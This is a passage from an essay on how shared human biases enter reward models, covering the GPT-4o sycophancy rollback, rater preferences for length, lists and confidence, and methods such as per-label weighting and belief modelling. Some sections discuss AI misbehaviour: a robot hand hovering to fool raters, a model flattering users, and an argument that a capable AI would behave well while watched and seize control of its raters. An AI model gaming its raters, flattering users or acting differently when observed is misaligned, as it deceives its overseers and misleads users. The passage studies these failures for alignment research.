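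The developer can separate annotators' beliefs from their values by asking when the treaty was signed and, separately, how much a wrong date should count against a comforting answer. The developer can then show them the date and ask them to compare the answers again. If they still disagree, the textbook doesn't fully explain their disagreement. The question about disciplining a pet may need the same approach, since some people may approve of hitting a dog only because they believe it works.

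This check requires the developer to know the relevant fact and to suspect that annotators have it wrong. Here the annotators' disagreement gave the developer a reason to check. If everyone had learned from the same textbook, the labels would have agreed and shown no sign of the mistake.

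## Tendencies that most evaluators share

If almost everyone makes the same mistake every time, repeating a question or comparing annotators won't reveal it. In *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Predicting their ratings well means predicting these errors too, so a good reward model gives high scores to whatever fools people. He concludes that a very capable AI that perfectly learned and maximised those ratings would kill the people who gave them.

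OpenAI researchers described a harmless example in 2017. People judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. More raters watching from the same angle would have made the same mistake.

### Would a small error be fatal?

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre and Wentworth (2023) discuss why a slightly wrong reward model would be lethal rather than slightly harmful. Wentworth answers that small errors are fine if they stay small everywhere, but that a score can be roughly right during training and wildly wrong in situations that a more capable AI could bring about. For example, if the ratings amount to people's reactions to snapshots of the world, an AI that maximised them would perfect whatever the cameras could see, regardless of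 what happened to everything else.

Tyre objects that raters would punish anything like this in training. Wentworth replies that an AI with an accurate picture of the rating process would behave well in a simulation, because the real raters are watching, and would seize control of the raters once it could. Tyre finds this plausible but isn't fully convinced, because an AI might learn a simple aversion to hurting people long before it can model how its ratings are produced.

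A commenter who had proved theorems on the question with Drake Thomas describes the rating as

U = V + X,

where V is the true value and X is the error. Suppose the two are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally. An answer rated 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average, so seeking higher ratings keeps bringing real improvement. But if huge errors are much more common than huge values, the very highest ratings come almost entirely from error. Another commenter objects that this model assumes every rating contains some of the true value, with the error merely added on top. The robot hand got its high ratings without grasping anything.

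In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agrees with Yudkowsky that there is probably no reward function we would want an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as possible. But Christiano thinks experiments and failures with weaker systems can teach us a lot beforehand, and is most hopeful about reward functions that become smarter alongside the AI in training.

Yudkowsky calls the errors in human feedback systematic "from the outside standpoint of what we'd hoped to transfer". We can therefore call a shared tendency an error only after saying what we hoped to transfer, and people disagree about that for several common tendencies.

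### Finding out what a reward model has absorbed

A developer can at least measure which tendencies have reached the reward model. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with 160,800 pairs of dialogues that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. A language model recorded whether each dialogue had any of 19 features. Two were "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the developer wants the reward model to learn. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features that it might pick up by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted

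reward = prompt effect + sum of the imprints of the features present + remainder.

A feature's imprint is the number of points a response gains by having it, if nothing else changes. Before training on these comparisons, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text. Afterwards it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Training also weakened the reward for eloquence, reducing its imprint from 1.40 to 0.81.

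Revel and colleagues also looked for "alignment resistance", meaning pairs in which the trained reward model still scores the rejected response higher. This happened in 26% of pairs. The table shows how training changed the reward model's verdicts, and how often the language model that had recorded the features sided with the human label:

| Reward model's verdict | Share of pairs | Language model sided with the human |
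|---|---|---|
| Matched the human label before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Matched it only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Never matched it | 18% | 34% |
| Matched it only before training | 8% | 47% |

When the reward model never learned to match the human label, the language model usually disagreed with that label too. The annotators may have made mistakes, or the pairs may have been ambiguous, as Revel and colleagues suspect many were. But the two models could also share a bias that the annotators lack. When the researchers rewrote responses in a more positive tone, the reward model disagreed with the human labels more often, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from a flaw in the reward model.

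The reward model was small and is now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful for finding pairs that a person should read. But it can't show that eloquence is a spoiler, because Revel and colleagues classified it as one before they measured anything, and the imprint would be 0.81 whether or not they were right.

### Length, lists and a confident tone

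People may like long answers as a proxy for thoroughness, since the two usually go together, or they may simply have a taste for reading more. Comparisons alone are not enough to determine which.

Annotators probably don't even share a preference for length. The market research and annotation company Prolific runs a project called HUMAINE, in which people compare two anonymous chatbots. Participants send each message to both chatbots, and must send at least three before they rate the pair on four qualities and pick an overall winner (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* extends the analysis to 51 models and about 50,000 decisive votes from people in Britain and the United States. Among those votes, more verbose responses won slightly less often than others.

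This needn't conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who traced many disagreements between annotators to length. If some people like long answers and others like short ones, length can matter a lot to individuals but hardly at all on average. Prolific also had a language model score verbosity, and such a score may reflect padding more than length. Participants complained about "walls of text" from the same chatbots they praised for thoroughness.

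Prolific's headline result is that there were 2.49 "taste wins" for every "cheap win". A taste win is when the more effective answer wins without being longer or more flattering, and a cheap win is when a less effective answer wins and is longer or more flattering. Prolific also reports a gap of about 10 percentage points between the two in mid-2025. If the ratio was the same then, taste wins were about 17% of votes, cheap wins were about 7%, and the remaining three quarters were neither. The ratio is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that effectiveness influences people 2.5 times as much as length or flattery does. Prolific recruits its own participants and sells access to them, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary people judge well.

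Lists are a better example of a shared preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that when only one of two responses in a sample of training data used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The paper also rewrote answers as lists, trying to change nothing else, and preference models chose the list version 89.5% of the time. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, so people evidently liked the lists too.

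Numbered points can make a weak argument look organised and can break up a good argument that needs connected prose, which is a reason to correct evaluators' preference for lists. But lists are easier to scan, and Hume would presumably treat a liking for them as he treated a liking for concise writing. A developer could test how well people understand the same content as prose or as a list. If the list helps, the preference tracks something useful. If not, the developer could tell annotators so and ask them to choose again. Those who liked lists as an aid to understanding should then change their minds, and those who still prefer lists probably like them for their own sake.

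A confident tone is more worrying, because readers often assume that a confident answer is right. In Prolific's data, when two responses were otherwise equal, the one whose confidence matched the evidence better by one standard deviation won slightly less often, about 48% of the time. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier work by Tom Hosking and others, who found that assertive wording biases ratings and that ratings underrepresent factual errors. Participants rarely used HUMAINE's separate question about trust, ethics and safety to mark such differences. They chose a tie on that question in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% when choosing the overall winner.

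Someone choosing between two trains may reasonably want a recommendation without a paragraph of caveats, so a developer shouldn't remove every reward for definite answers. The developer could collect checkable answers and compare how often confident and hedged ones are right. If confident answers are no more accurate but people trust them more, the developer should stop rewarding unsupported certainty. Annotators can still prefer a brief "take the 9:14" when good evidence supports it.

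Some of the voting patterns HUMAINE measured seem to be lasting traits of the evaluators. In 42% of votes, people rated one chatbot better on nearly every quality. In 41%, the chatbots tied on some qualities and the others decided the vote. In the remaining 17%, people chose a chatbot they had rated worse on at least one quality. A person who showed one pattern was 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again with different chatbots and topics. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged.

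These patterns might partly reflect how people fill in forms. A single factor explained 65% of the variation in the five ratings, which suggests that many participants form one overall impression and let it influence every rating. Prolific found that people are stable in how they decide, but it hasn't yet asked the same people to repeat the same comparisons, so they may not be stable in which answer they choose.

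### Agreement and flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and three days later it began withdrawing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

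OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the update's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The case shows that users' approval can be a poor guide to whether a model is good for them, though it doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up ratings, since the update included several changes at once.

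Experiments suggest that people reward flattery much less than this story implies. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people compared replies to opinionated questions such as whether modern art is just lazy. They chose the more sycophantic version only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time.

HUMAINE did find a reward for flattery. The table gives odds ratios, which show how much the odds of winning change when a response has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival:

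| Feature | All votes pooled | Allowing for each model's overall strength |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The more flattering of two otherwise equal responses wins 57% of the time according to the pooled figure for sycophancy, and 53% according to the adjusted figure. Suppose half of a starting model's responses are more flattering than the other half by this amount. Training with λ = 1/3 would raise their share to 58% if the reward model learned the adjusted figure, and to 70% if it learned the pooled figure.

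Prolific concludes that pooling more than doubles the apparent reward for flattery, and attributes this to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That explanation seems backwards. If the flattering models were weak, they would lose more often, and pooling would make flattery look less rewarding. The figures fit better if the more flattering models were also more popular, perhaps for other reasons. But if a model is popular partly because it flatters everyone, adjusting for its overall strength removes some of the effect Prolific wants to measure, so the true reward could be larger than the adjusted figure.

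People might reward flattery in HUMAINE but not in the rewriting experiment because HUMAINE's participants judged their own conversations. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt, because they probably hold any mistaken belief it contains. Both studies and the thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT's users fit this conjecture, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

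A bias towards agreement in the labels doesn't always lead a reward model to reward agreement. Suppose annotators prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth, exceptionally good correction to the agreeing answer 99% of the time. Most annotators favour agreement in nine of the ten pairs, yet a reward model fitted to these preferences would score the corrections about 0.1 points higher on average. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On 30–40% of these questions, public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

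The case for correcting false agreement is strong. Suppose someone plans to leave their job to sell candles, and their own figures show that they couldn't pay the rent. If a chatbot calls the plan brilliant, the praise pleases them mainly because they think it is sincere and informed. It would probably lose its appeal if they learned that the chatbot praises every plan. A preference that depends on such a false belief fails most tests of idealised judgement.

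Support is different from false agreement, and some people want a lot of support. They may know that their plan is risky and want help facing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update, says that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users. If a developer penalized all warmth, the model would lecture the candle-maker and give the frightened history student only a date.

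To tell whether someone prefers an agreeing reply because they share its false belief or because they want support, a developer could have the person who wrote the prompt and a stranger rate the same replies. If only the writer prefers the agreeing reply, shared belief is a likely cause, although the stranger may have missed how much the writer needed encouragement. The developer could then correct the false belief, remove the false claims from the warmer reply, and ask the writer to choose again. If the writer still prefers the warmer reply, they want support.

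### A clear error for comparison

The conjunction fallacy can be recognized as an error without this kind of investigation. Suppose one forecast gives a 5% chance that a town will flood next year, and another gives a 2% chance that a dam will break and flood it. Many people find the second scenario more convincing, but it can't be more likely, because it is only one of the ways the town could flood.

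An emergency planner may still find the second forecast more useful, since it shows where to send engineers. The developer should therefore correct evaluators' judgments of which forecast is more likely, but preserve their preference for the one with more practical detail. Anyone who doubts the correction can test it by offering people bets. Whenever a bet on the dam pays out, an equal bet on the flood does too, regardless of what the person values or how long they reflect.

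### Impatience and loss aversion

Suppose a user with a £1,000 bonus and a high-interest credit card debt asks an assistant what to do with the money, and most annotators prefer the reply that suggests a holiday. Whether this is a mistake depends partly on whether impatience is irrational, which philosophers and economists have long disputed. The economist Frank Ramsey, writing about saving in 1928, argued that people discount later enjoyments because their imagination is weak. Rawls also held that a rational person cares equally about all parts of their life. Hume thought that preferring a lesser good to a greater one is not contrary to reason, and the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that we may reasonably care less about a distant future self with whom we will have little in common.

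Economists usually accept steady impatience but object to impatience that changes with the date. Someone may prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they will want to reverse their choice. In Read and van Leeuwen's study of snacks, many workers who had chosen something healthy a week ahead switched to something unhealthy on the day.

The reversal shows that the two choices conflict, but not which was right. The earlier choice may be more prudent, or it may be stricter only because its effects still seem distant. There is better evidence that the later choice is a mistake if people give something up to prevent it, for example by locking money in a savings account, and are still glad of it afterward. A developer could ask users about a holiday before they book it, while they are away and when the next card bill arrives. Ratings collected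 within seconds of a reply capture only their view before booking. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem with the GPT-4o update in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Many people refuse a coin toss that would win them £150 or cost them £100. Someone who refused 100 such tosses, one at a time, would give up an average gain of £2,500 to avoid a less than 2% chance of losing money overall. Refusing them all looks like a mistake for a person with savings, but refusing a single toss is sensible for someone who needs the £100 for rent. Even a richer person may reasonably want to avoid the misery of losing.

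A developer could describe the same outcomes in a reply as either gains or losses. If people's choices change, the description is influencing them. If they dread the outcome under either description, loss aversion may be a real attitude towards it. The developer could also check whether losses turn out to be as painful as people expect.

But these checks may give different results. In the discussion with Tyre, Wentworth notes that people's predicted, experienced and remembered happiness often differ. Queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory of it. If someone enjoys remembering the holiday but was bored for most of it, a later rating won't show whether the money was well spent unless we first decide which kind of happiness counts.

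### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

People tend to blame someone more for causing harm than for letting the same harm happen, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In 1990, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked participants about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but sometimes kills. Many would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than 10 in 10,000, even though refusing a vaccine that killed 5 in 10,000 would double a child's risk of death.

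Many philosophers defend a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Most people think it would be monstrous for a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, even though refusing means four more people die. Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn argued that we have stronger duties not to harm people than to help them. On Quinn's account, people would lack proper authority over their own bodies if others were allowed to kill them whenever it was useful. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reply that being allowed to die is no better for the five patients than being killed, and that our reluctance to act may come from a wish to avoid personal guilt.

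Chatbots appear to have this tendency more strongly than people do. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, a 2025 paper in PNAS, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more than the participants did when breaking a moral rule would produce a better result. They were also more altruistic in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, so greater caution alone does not explain how they differed from the participants.

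A later study in the same paper found that most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no". Rewording a question so that "no" meant acting could therefore flip their advice. This second bias is much easier to classify. Someone may believe that killing is worse than letting die, but no serious moral view makes the right choice depend on whether the question is phrased in terms of acting or refraining. A developer can correct this bias without settling the argument about acts and omissions.

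Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably arise when developers turn a model into a chatbot. Training on human preferences could amplify a modest leaning among annotators. If 60% of them prefer advice not to act, and the starting model gives such advice half the time, training with λ = 1/3 would make the model give it 77% of the time. But developers also teach chatbots to be careful in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from annotators.

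The stronger leaning towards inaction may need different treatment in different cases. The surgeon would kill one person to save others, so the patient's rights give a reason to refuse. With the vaccine, the same child faces the risks of both the vaccine and the disease, so nobody is sacrificed for someone else. A developer could describe both risks to an annotator who advises against the vaccine and ask which they would choose in the child's place. If they would choose the vaccine, their advice probably protects the parent from guilt at the child's expense. If they would refuse it, knowing that this doubles their risk of death, they may hold a moral view about causing harm that many others would reject.

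## How reward learning can filter deviations

A developer can ask one annotator why they advise against a vaccine and find out whether the advice comes from a mistake. But a reward model may need hundreds of thousands of comparisons, too many to ask annotators about one by one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to deal with errors in bulk, by changing either how the reward model learns from judgements or how developers collect them.

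Some common remedies don't correct errors that most people share. Filtering out inconsistent annotators leaves consistent mistakes in place, and a distributional reward model captures how much people disagree but not who is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that correcting these shared errors requires a judgement about what counts as an error. The methods differ in who makes that judgement and when.

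### Giving suspect choices less weight

The rationality parameter β already represents how reliable a judgement is, so lowering it is a natural way to discount unreliable ones. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β by assigning people goals, which made their mistakes visible. They then used the estimate to infer other goals from people's behaviour.

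Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β, which represents how reliably people choose the better option, too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option that is two points worse. Under the true reward, this choice has a probability of 27% at β = 0.5 but only 0.25% at β = 3, so at the higher setting a single mistake can make the true reward look almost impossible. In simulations, fitting β helped when people were short-sighted but not when they were over-optimistic. The researchers also tested the method on real people, but with only seven participants.

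Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the prompt, the answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The formula is then

β = logistic(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In their main experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so β is about 0.95 when D is 0.3, and about 0.05 when D is 0.5. The reward model learns from the usual loss, with each label's β inside it:

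loss = −log(logistic(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

Suppose four annotators answer the Linda problem. Three choose the feminist bank teller and one chooses the bank teller. Let d be the sound answer's score minus the biased answer's score, let β₁ be the weight of the sound choice, and let β₂ be the weight of each biased choice. The total loss is

−log(logistic(β₁d)) − 3 log(logistic(−β₂d)).

When the two scores are equal, the sound label pulls d up with a strength of β₁/2, and the three biased labels pull it down with a strength of 3β₂/2. The fitted reward therefore favours the sound answer only if β₁ is more than three times β₂. If D is 0.3 for the sound choice and 0.5 for the biased ones, this condition holds easily and the sound answer scores 2.6 points higher. If D is 0.1 for the sound choice and 0.3 for the biased ones, β₁ is 1.00 and β₂ is 0.95, so the biased answer scores higher even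 though the judge correctly rated the biased choices as more suspect.

Using the same β for all four labels never corrects the bias, because lowering β stretches the reward scale without changing which answer ranks higher. The biased answer leads by 1.1 points at β = 1 and by 2.2 points at β = 0.5. Giving the labels different values of β doesn't help either if all four annotators choose the feminist bank teller. Every label then favors the biased answer, so a low β makes the reward model learn that preference more slowly but doesn't reverse it.

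### How well the weighting worked

The main test used CogBias, a collection of about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a sound option and a biased one, then generated labels that favoured the biased option in a fixed proportion. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and counted how often that model chose the sound option:

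| Biased labels for each sound label | β = 1 for every label | β varied by label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model chose the sound option 42.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After training with a fixed β on three biased labels for every sound one, it chose the sound option less than 2% of the time, even though 25% of the labels were sound. Training had severely exaggerated the bias in the data. Varying β prevented this and left the model choosing the sound option more often than it did before training.

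Results varied widely around the 67.6% average, depending on the kind of bias. For 21 kinds, the judge identified the more biased option more than 85% of the time, and the model improved on each by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β version. For four kinds, the judge was right less than 55% of the time, and the model improved by at most one point.

The threefold condition helps explain this. Suppose that β is close to 1 when D is low and close to 0 when D is high, and that the reward model learns one general tendency for each kind of bias. If the judge is right about a share *a* of the questions, the average β is about *a* for sound choices and 1 − *a* for biased ones. With three biased labels to each sound one, the sound options win only if *a* is greater than 3(1 − *a*), so the judge has to be right more than 75% of the time. With five to one, the threshold is about 83%. This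 fits Horter and colleagues' report that every kind of bias with almost no improvement had a judge accuracy below 80%.

They argue that the method works even with a poor judge. When they added noise to the judge's estimates until it was right only 57% of the time, the average helpful change in β was still slightly larger than the average harmful one. But they didn't train a model on the noisier weights, and by the calculation above, a judge that weak couldn't overcome a three-to-one majority.

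A smaller experiment, with 205 questions, shows why the judge has to assess the choice as well as the question. When β depended only on whether the question was likely to elicit bias, the model did no better than with a fixed β, because sound and biased choices on the same question got the same weight. Assessing the choice avoids down-weighting an annotator with statistical training who gets the Linda problem right.

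These results depend on conditions that a developer will often lack. The labels did not come from people, and every question had a known answer. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ by checking which values best separated sound choices from biased ones. They also used 20 questions with known answers for each kind of bias to find where the judge's estimates were systematically backwards, and reversed them. Nobody can do this for questions that have no known answer, such as how much a wrong date should count against a comforting reply.

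This filtering could go wrong with the late-shift annotator. Suppose the judge treats a preference for the long armistice answer as length bias, and sets D at 0.6 for choosing the long answer and 0.4 for the short one. A label for the long answer then has a weight of 0.0025 and a label for the short one 0.5, so one label for the short answer counts as much as 200 for the long one. The judge has no information about the annotator's reasons, so D is the same whether the annotator was tired, ignorant of the treaty's date or concerned for a frightened student.

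Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defence is good for the conjunction fallacy but weaker for base-rate neglect, which they also tested, because it is unclear whether the textbook answer to the taxi problem is right.

### Outcomes and decisions

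Some judgements look like errors only because the reward model has the wrong idea of what the annotator was judging. The problem is clearest when an AI acts over many steps, as when it drives a car, and annotators compare short clips of its behaviour. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward:

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(total reward of clip 1 − total reward of clip 2).

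Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare the quality of the decisions instead. They define the regret of a clip as

regret = V(start) − (total reward + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that the AI could still collect from that point on. Regret measures how much the AI gave up by acting as it did, and people should tend to prefer the clip with less of it. (The formula is for cases where chance plays no part.)

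Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. The first clip shows the car heading for the wall and stops just before an unavoidable crash. In the second, the car starts close to crashing but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape costs 1 point and a crash costs 50. The first clip has a total reward of 0 and the second −1, so the usual model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first. But the first has a regret of 0 − (0 − 50) = 50, and the second has a regret of −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. Almost everyone would presumably prefer the second clip, and a reward model based on total reward would have to treat their choice as a mistake.

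Judging by total reward can also confuse luck with judgement. Imagine a gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe option worth 0. People who judge only outcomes will prefer a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. They would have the same preferences if the prize were 9 points, so unless their choices contained some noise, nobody could learn from them whether the gamble is worth taking. People who judge decisions would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 points and the safe option when it is 9, whatever the outcome.

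To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game with known payoffs and collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total reward model and 0.69 for a coin toss, which correspond to probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for a typical choice. The regret model was only slightly better, and both models left much of what people did unexplained.

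The choice between the models usually makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer. Both answers to the student start from the same question, so V(start) cancels out. If the conversation then ends, V(end) is zero, and the difference in regret is just the difference in total reward. If the conversation continues, an annotator may reasonably prefer a short answer that leads the student to ask for more, even if it seems less helpful by itself.

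The regret model assumes that people should judge decisions. If an annotator cares about the outcome, for example because they think an assistant should be held responsible for harm it caused through bad luck, the model will wrongly treat their feedback as a judgement of how well the assistant chose.

### What the annotator believed

The regret model also assumes that the AI will act perfectly after the clip ends, which annotators may not believe. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. An annotator who expects flawless driving will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car sometimes swerves, learning from that preference could lead it to drive off the cliff. The problem is that the annotator overestimated the car's ability, not that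 they had unusual values or made a slip.

Their model replaces the best possible future with the future the annotator expects. They tested the idea in simulation on a small grid with a goal and two cliffs, where the agent moved at random some of the time. Labels based on an accurate belief about the agent usually led to a higher average return than labels that assumed a perfect agent. The returns were −7.36 and −8.45 respectively when the agent moved at random half the time, and −3.70 and −4.07 when it did so 30% of the time. At 10%, however, wrongly assuming a perfect agent gave the better return, 3.11 against 1.47.

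Dandekar and colleagues then tried to change real people's beliefs. Some participants watched a video of a self-driving car obeying the rules and overtaking safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would prefer caution more about 65% of the time, ignoring ties.

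Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis covered only 46 people per group and only answers they were extremely confident about. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that beliefs about an AI can affect labels. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators representative examples of what the current system does. They warn that a developer could pick unrepresentative examples to get the labels it wants, which they call manipulation.

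Annotators can also be wrong about what the AI has already done, as when people rated a robot hand highly because it seemed to be holding a ball but was only hovering in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. The high rating would then count in favour of grasping the ball, not hovering in front of it.

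They describe each piece of behaviour by its features. The evaluator's score is the sum, over all features, of

how far they believe the feature is present × how much they value it.

Suppose the late-shift annotator gives the long armistice answer 80 out of 100, believing all its dates are right, and gives the short answer 60. They give 50 to another answer that is just as warm but contains a wrong date that they notice. The developer can infer that the annotator gives 80 points for warmth and subtracts 30 for a wrong date. The long answer is warm but also has a wrong date, so its corrected score is 50, which puts it below the short answer. The correction accounts for the error the annotator missed but keeps their own view of how much accuracy matters, much as an idealised judgement would.

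This works only if the annotator notices some errors. If they never notice a wrong date, their belief that an answer contains one is always zero, and no amount of feedback can reveal how much they would mind it. Lang and Forré prove a general version of this condition. They also assume that the developer knows what the annotator believes, which is rarely true. They suggest that features extracted from large AI models might be a good enough substitute for this knowledge, but they haven't tested this.

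Guessing an annotator's beliefs wrongly would do harm. If the annotator knew the treaty's date was wrong and still gave the long answer 80, that score already accounts for the error, and subtracting 30 would penalise the answer twice. The Catholic annotator's rating is a harder case. A developer who modelled her belief about communion as a mistake would change her rating of 2 out of 10 without having shown that she is wrong.

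### Changing how developers ask

Preventing an error is often easier than estimating its size afterwards. For instance, randomising the order of the answers removes the need to model the advantage of coming first, and repeating some questions without telling the raters helps show which ones to reword.

Recording the conditions in which people judge also helps. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats feedback as depending on the person's state, including their knowledge and exhaustion, and on the interface and the AI. A developer with such records could include questions with known answers throughout each shift. If annotators choose an option that is one point better 88% of the time in the morning but 62% of the time in the last hour, β is 2 in the morning and 0.5 in the last hour. At the start of training, a label from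 the last hour would then change the reward model a quarter as much as one from the morning. But this would also discount the tastes that annotators express in the last hour, even though tiredness may affect judgements about tone less than judgements about dates.

Training annotators is more powerful and riskier. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or the interface can influence which they judge. Their participants learned the rules of the delivery game in practice rounds. When comparing two examples of play, they could answer "same" or "can't tell" instead of choosing the one they preferred. Afterwards, the researchers excluded participants who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it.

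Excluding those people made sense because the game had stated payoffs, such as a $50 penalty for hitting a sheep. Annotators of chatbot answers usually have no stated payoffs. If a developer teaches them that a factual error always outweighs a kind tone, the late-shift annotator will learn to pick the short answer regardless of what they think the student needs. The labels will agree with one another and pass every consistency test. Weighting keeps the original label in the dataset, so someone can restore its influence later, but this kind of training prevents the annotator's own view from being recorded.

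Quality checks can have a similar effect. Dandekar and colleagues analysed only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, because in their experience low confidence on online platforms often means that people are rushing or not paying attention. However, some careful people rarely claim to be extremely confident about anything. A developer who applied the same rule to feedback on chatbot answers would get less of it from these people, who may well prefer a cautious tone.

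### Search engines and AI assistance

Another way to deal with ignorance is to let annotators look things up. The AI company Skywork did this for a series of reward models described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The company gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and had people check a small part of them under a strict protocol. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims, and had a language model run any code. They could consult language models on other questions, but had to make the final judgement themselves.

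The resulting "gold" labels became the standard for everything else. Liu and colleagues labelled the same comparisons again in other ways and measured how often the results matched:

| Who labelled the comparisons | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
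| The same, with similar gold examples to follow | 93% | 84% |

On objective questions, this is good evidence that tools help. A person who can't run a program may easily misjudge whether it works, and the gold labels depend on someone having checked. A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. Reward models averaged 71.0 before the researchers added newly checked data, 71.4 with data from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 74.2 with data from annotators who followed the full protocol with tools.

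For subjective questions, the figures measure agreement with the fewer than 20 annotators, some of them authors of the paper, who produced the gold labels. If someone else prefers the other of two poems, that counts as a failure to match. The language models in the last row also had similar gold examples to imitate, so their 84% may partly reflect how well they learned these annotators' tastes, and it doesn't show that they judge poems better than the people who matched 76% of the time.

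Liu and colleagues also discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't decide which answer was better, and prioritized objective questions with little controversy. This saves time and produces clear labels, but differences in taste are most likely to matter in close calls. In their early experiments, mixing opposite preferences led reward models to pick up irrelevant features, such as text format. They doubt that a single reward model can represent everyone.

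Before anyone labels a pair, a language model classifies the question as objective or subjective and writes a guideline for judging it. People who checked 500 of these classifications disagreed with one in eight. A misclassification matters more than an ordinary labelling error because the classification determines whether a dissenting annotator appears to be wrong or just to have a different opinion.

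At a later stage, reward models trained on the checked data determine which of the remaining labels to keep and which to reverse. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals, so about 8% of reversals would replace a label that people agreed with. Most of the original labels at this stage came from machines, which makes reversing them easier to defend. Reversing human labels by the same rule would go further than Horter and colleagues, who only reduce a label's influence and never claim that the annotator preferred the other answer.

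### Applying the methods to the late-shift label

The methods remove different deviations, and each can erase something worth keeping:

| Method | What it can remove | What it may wrongly erase | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower β for suspect choices | Biases that the judge recognises | Values that lead to the same choice as a bias | An accurate judge, some sound labels, and known answers for tuning |
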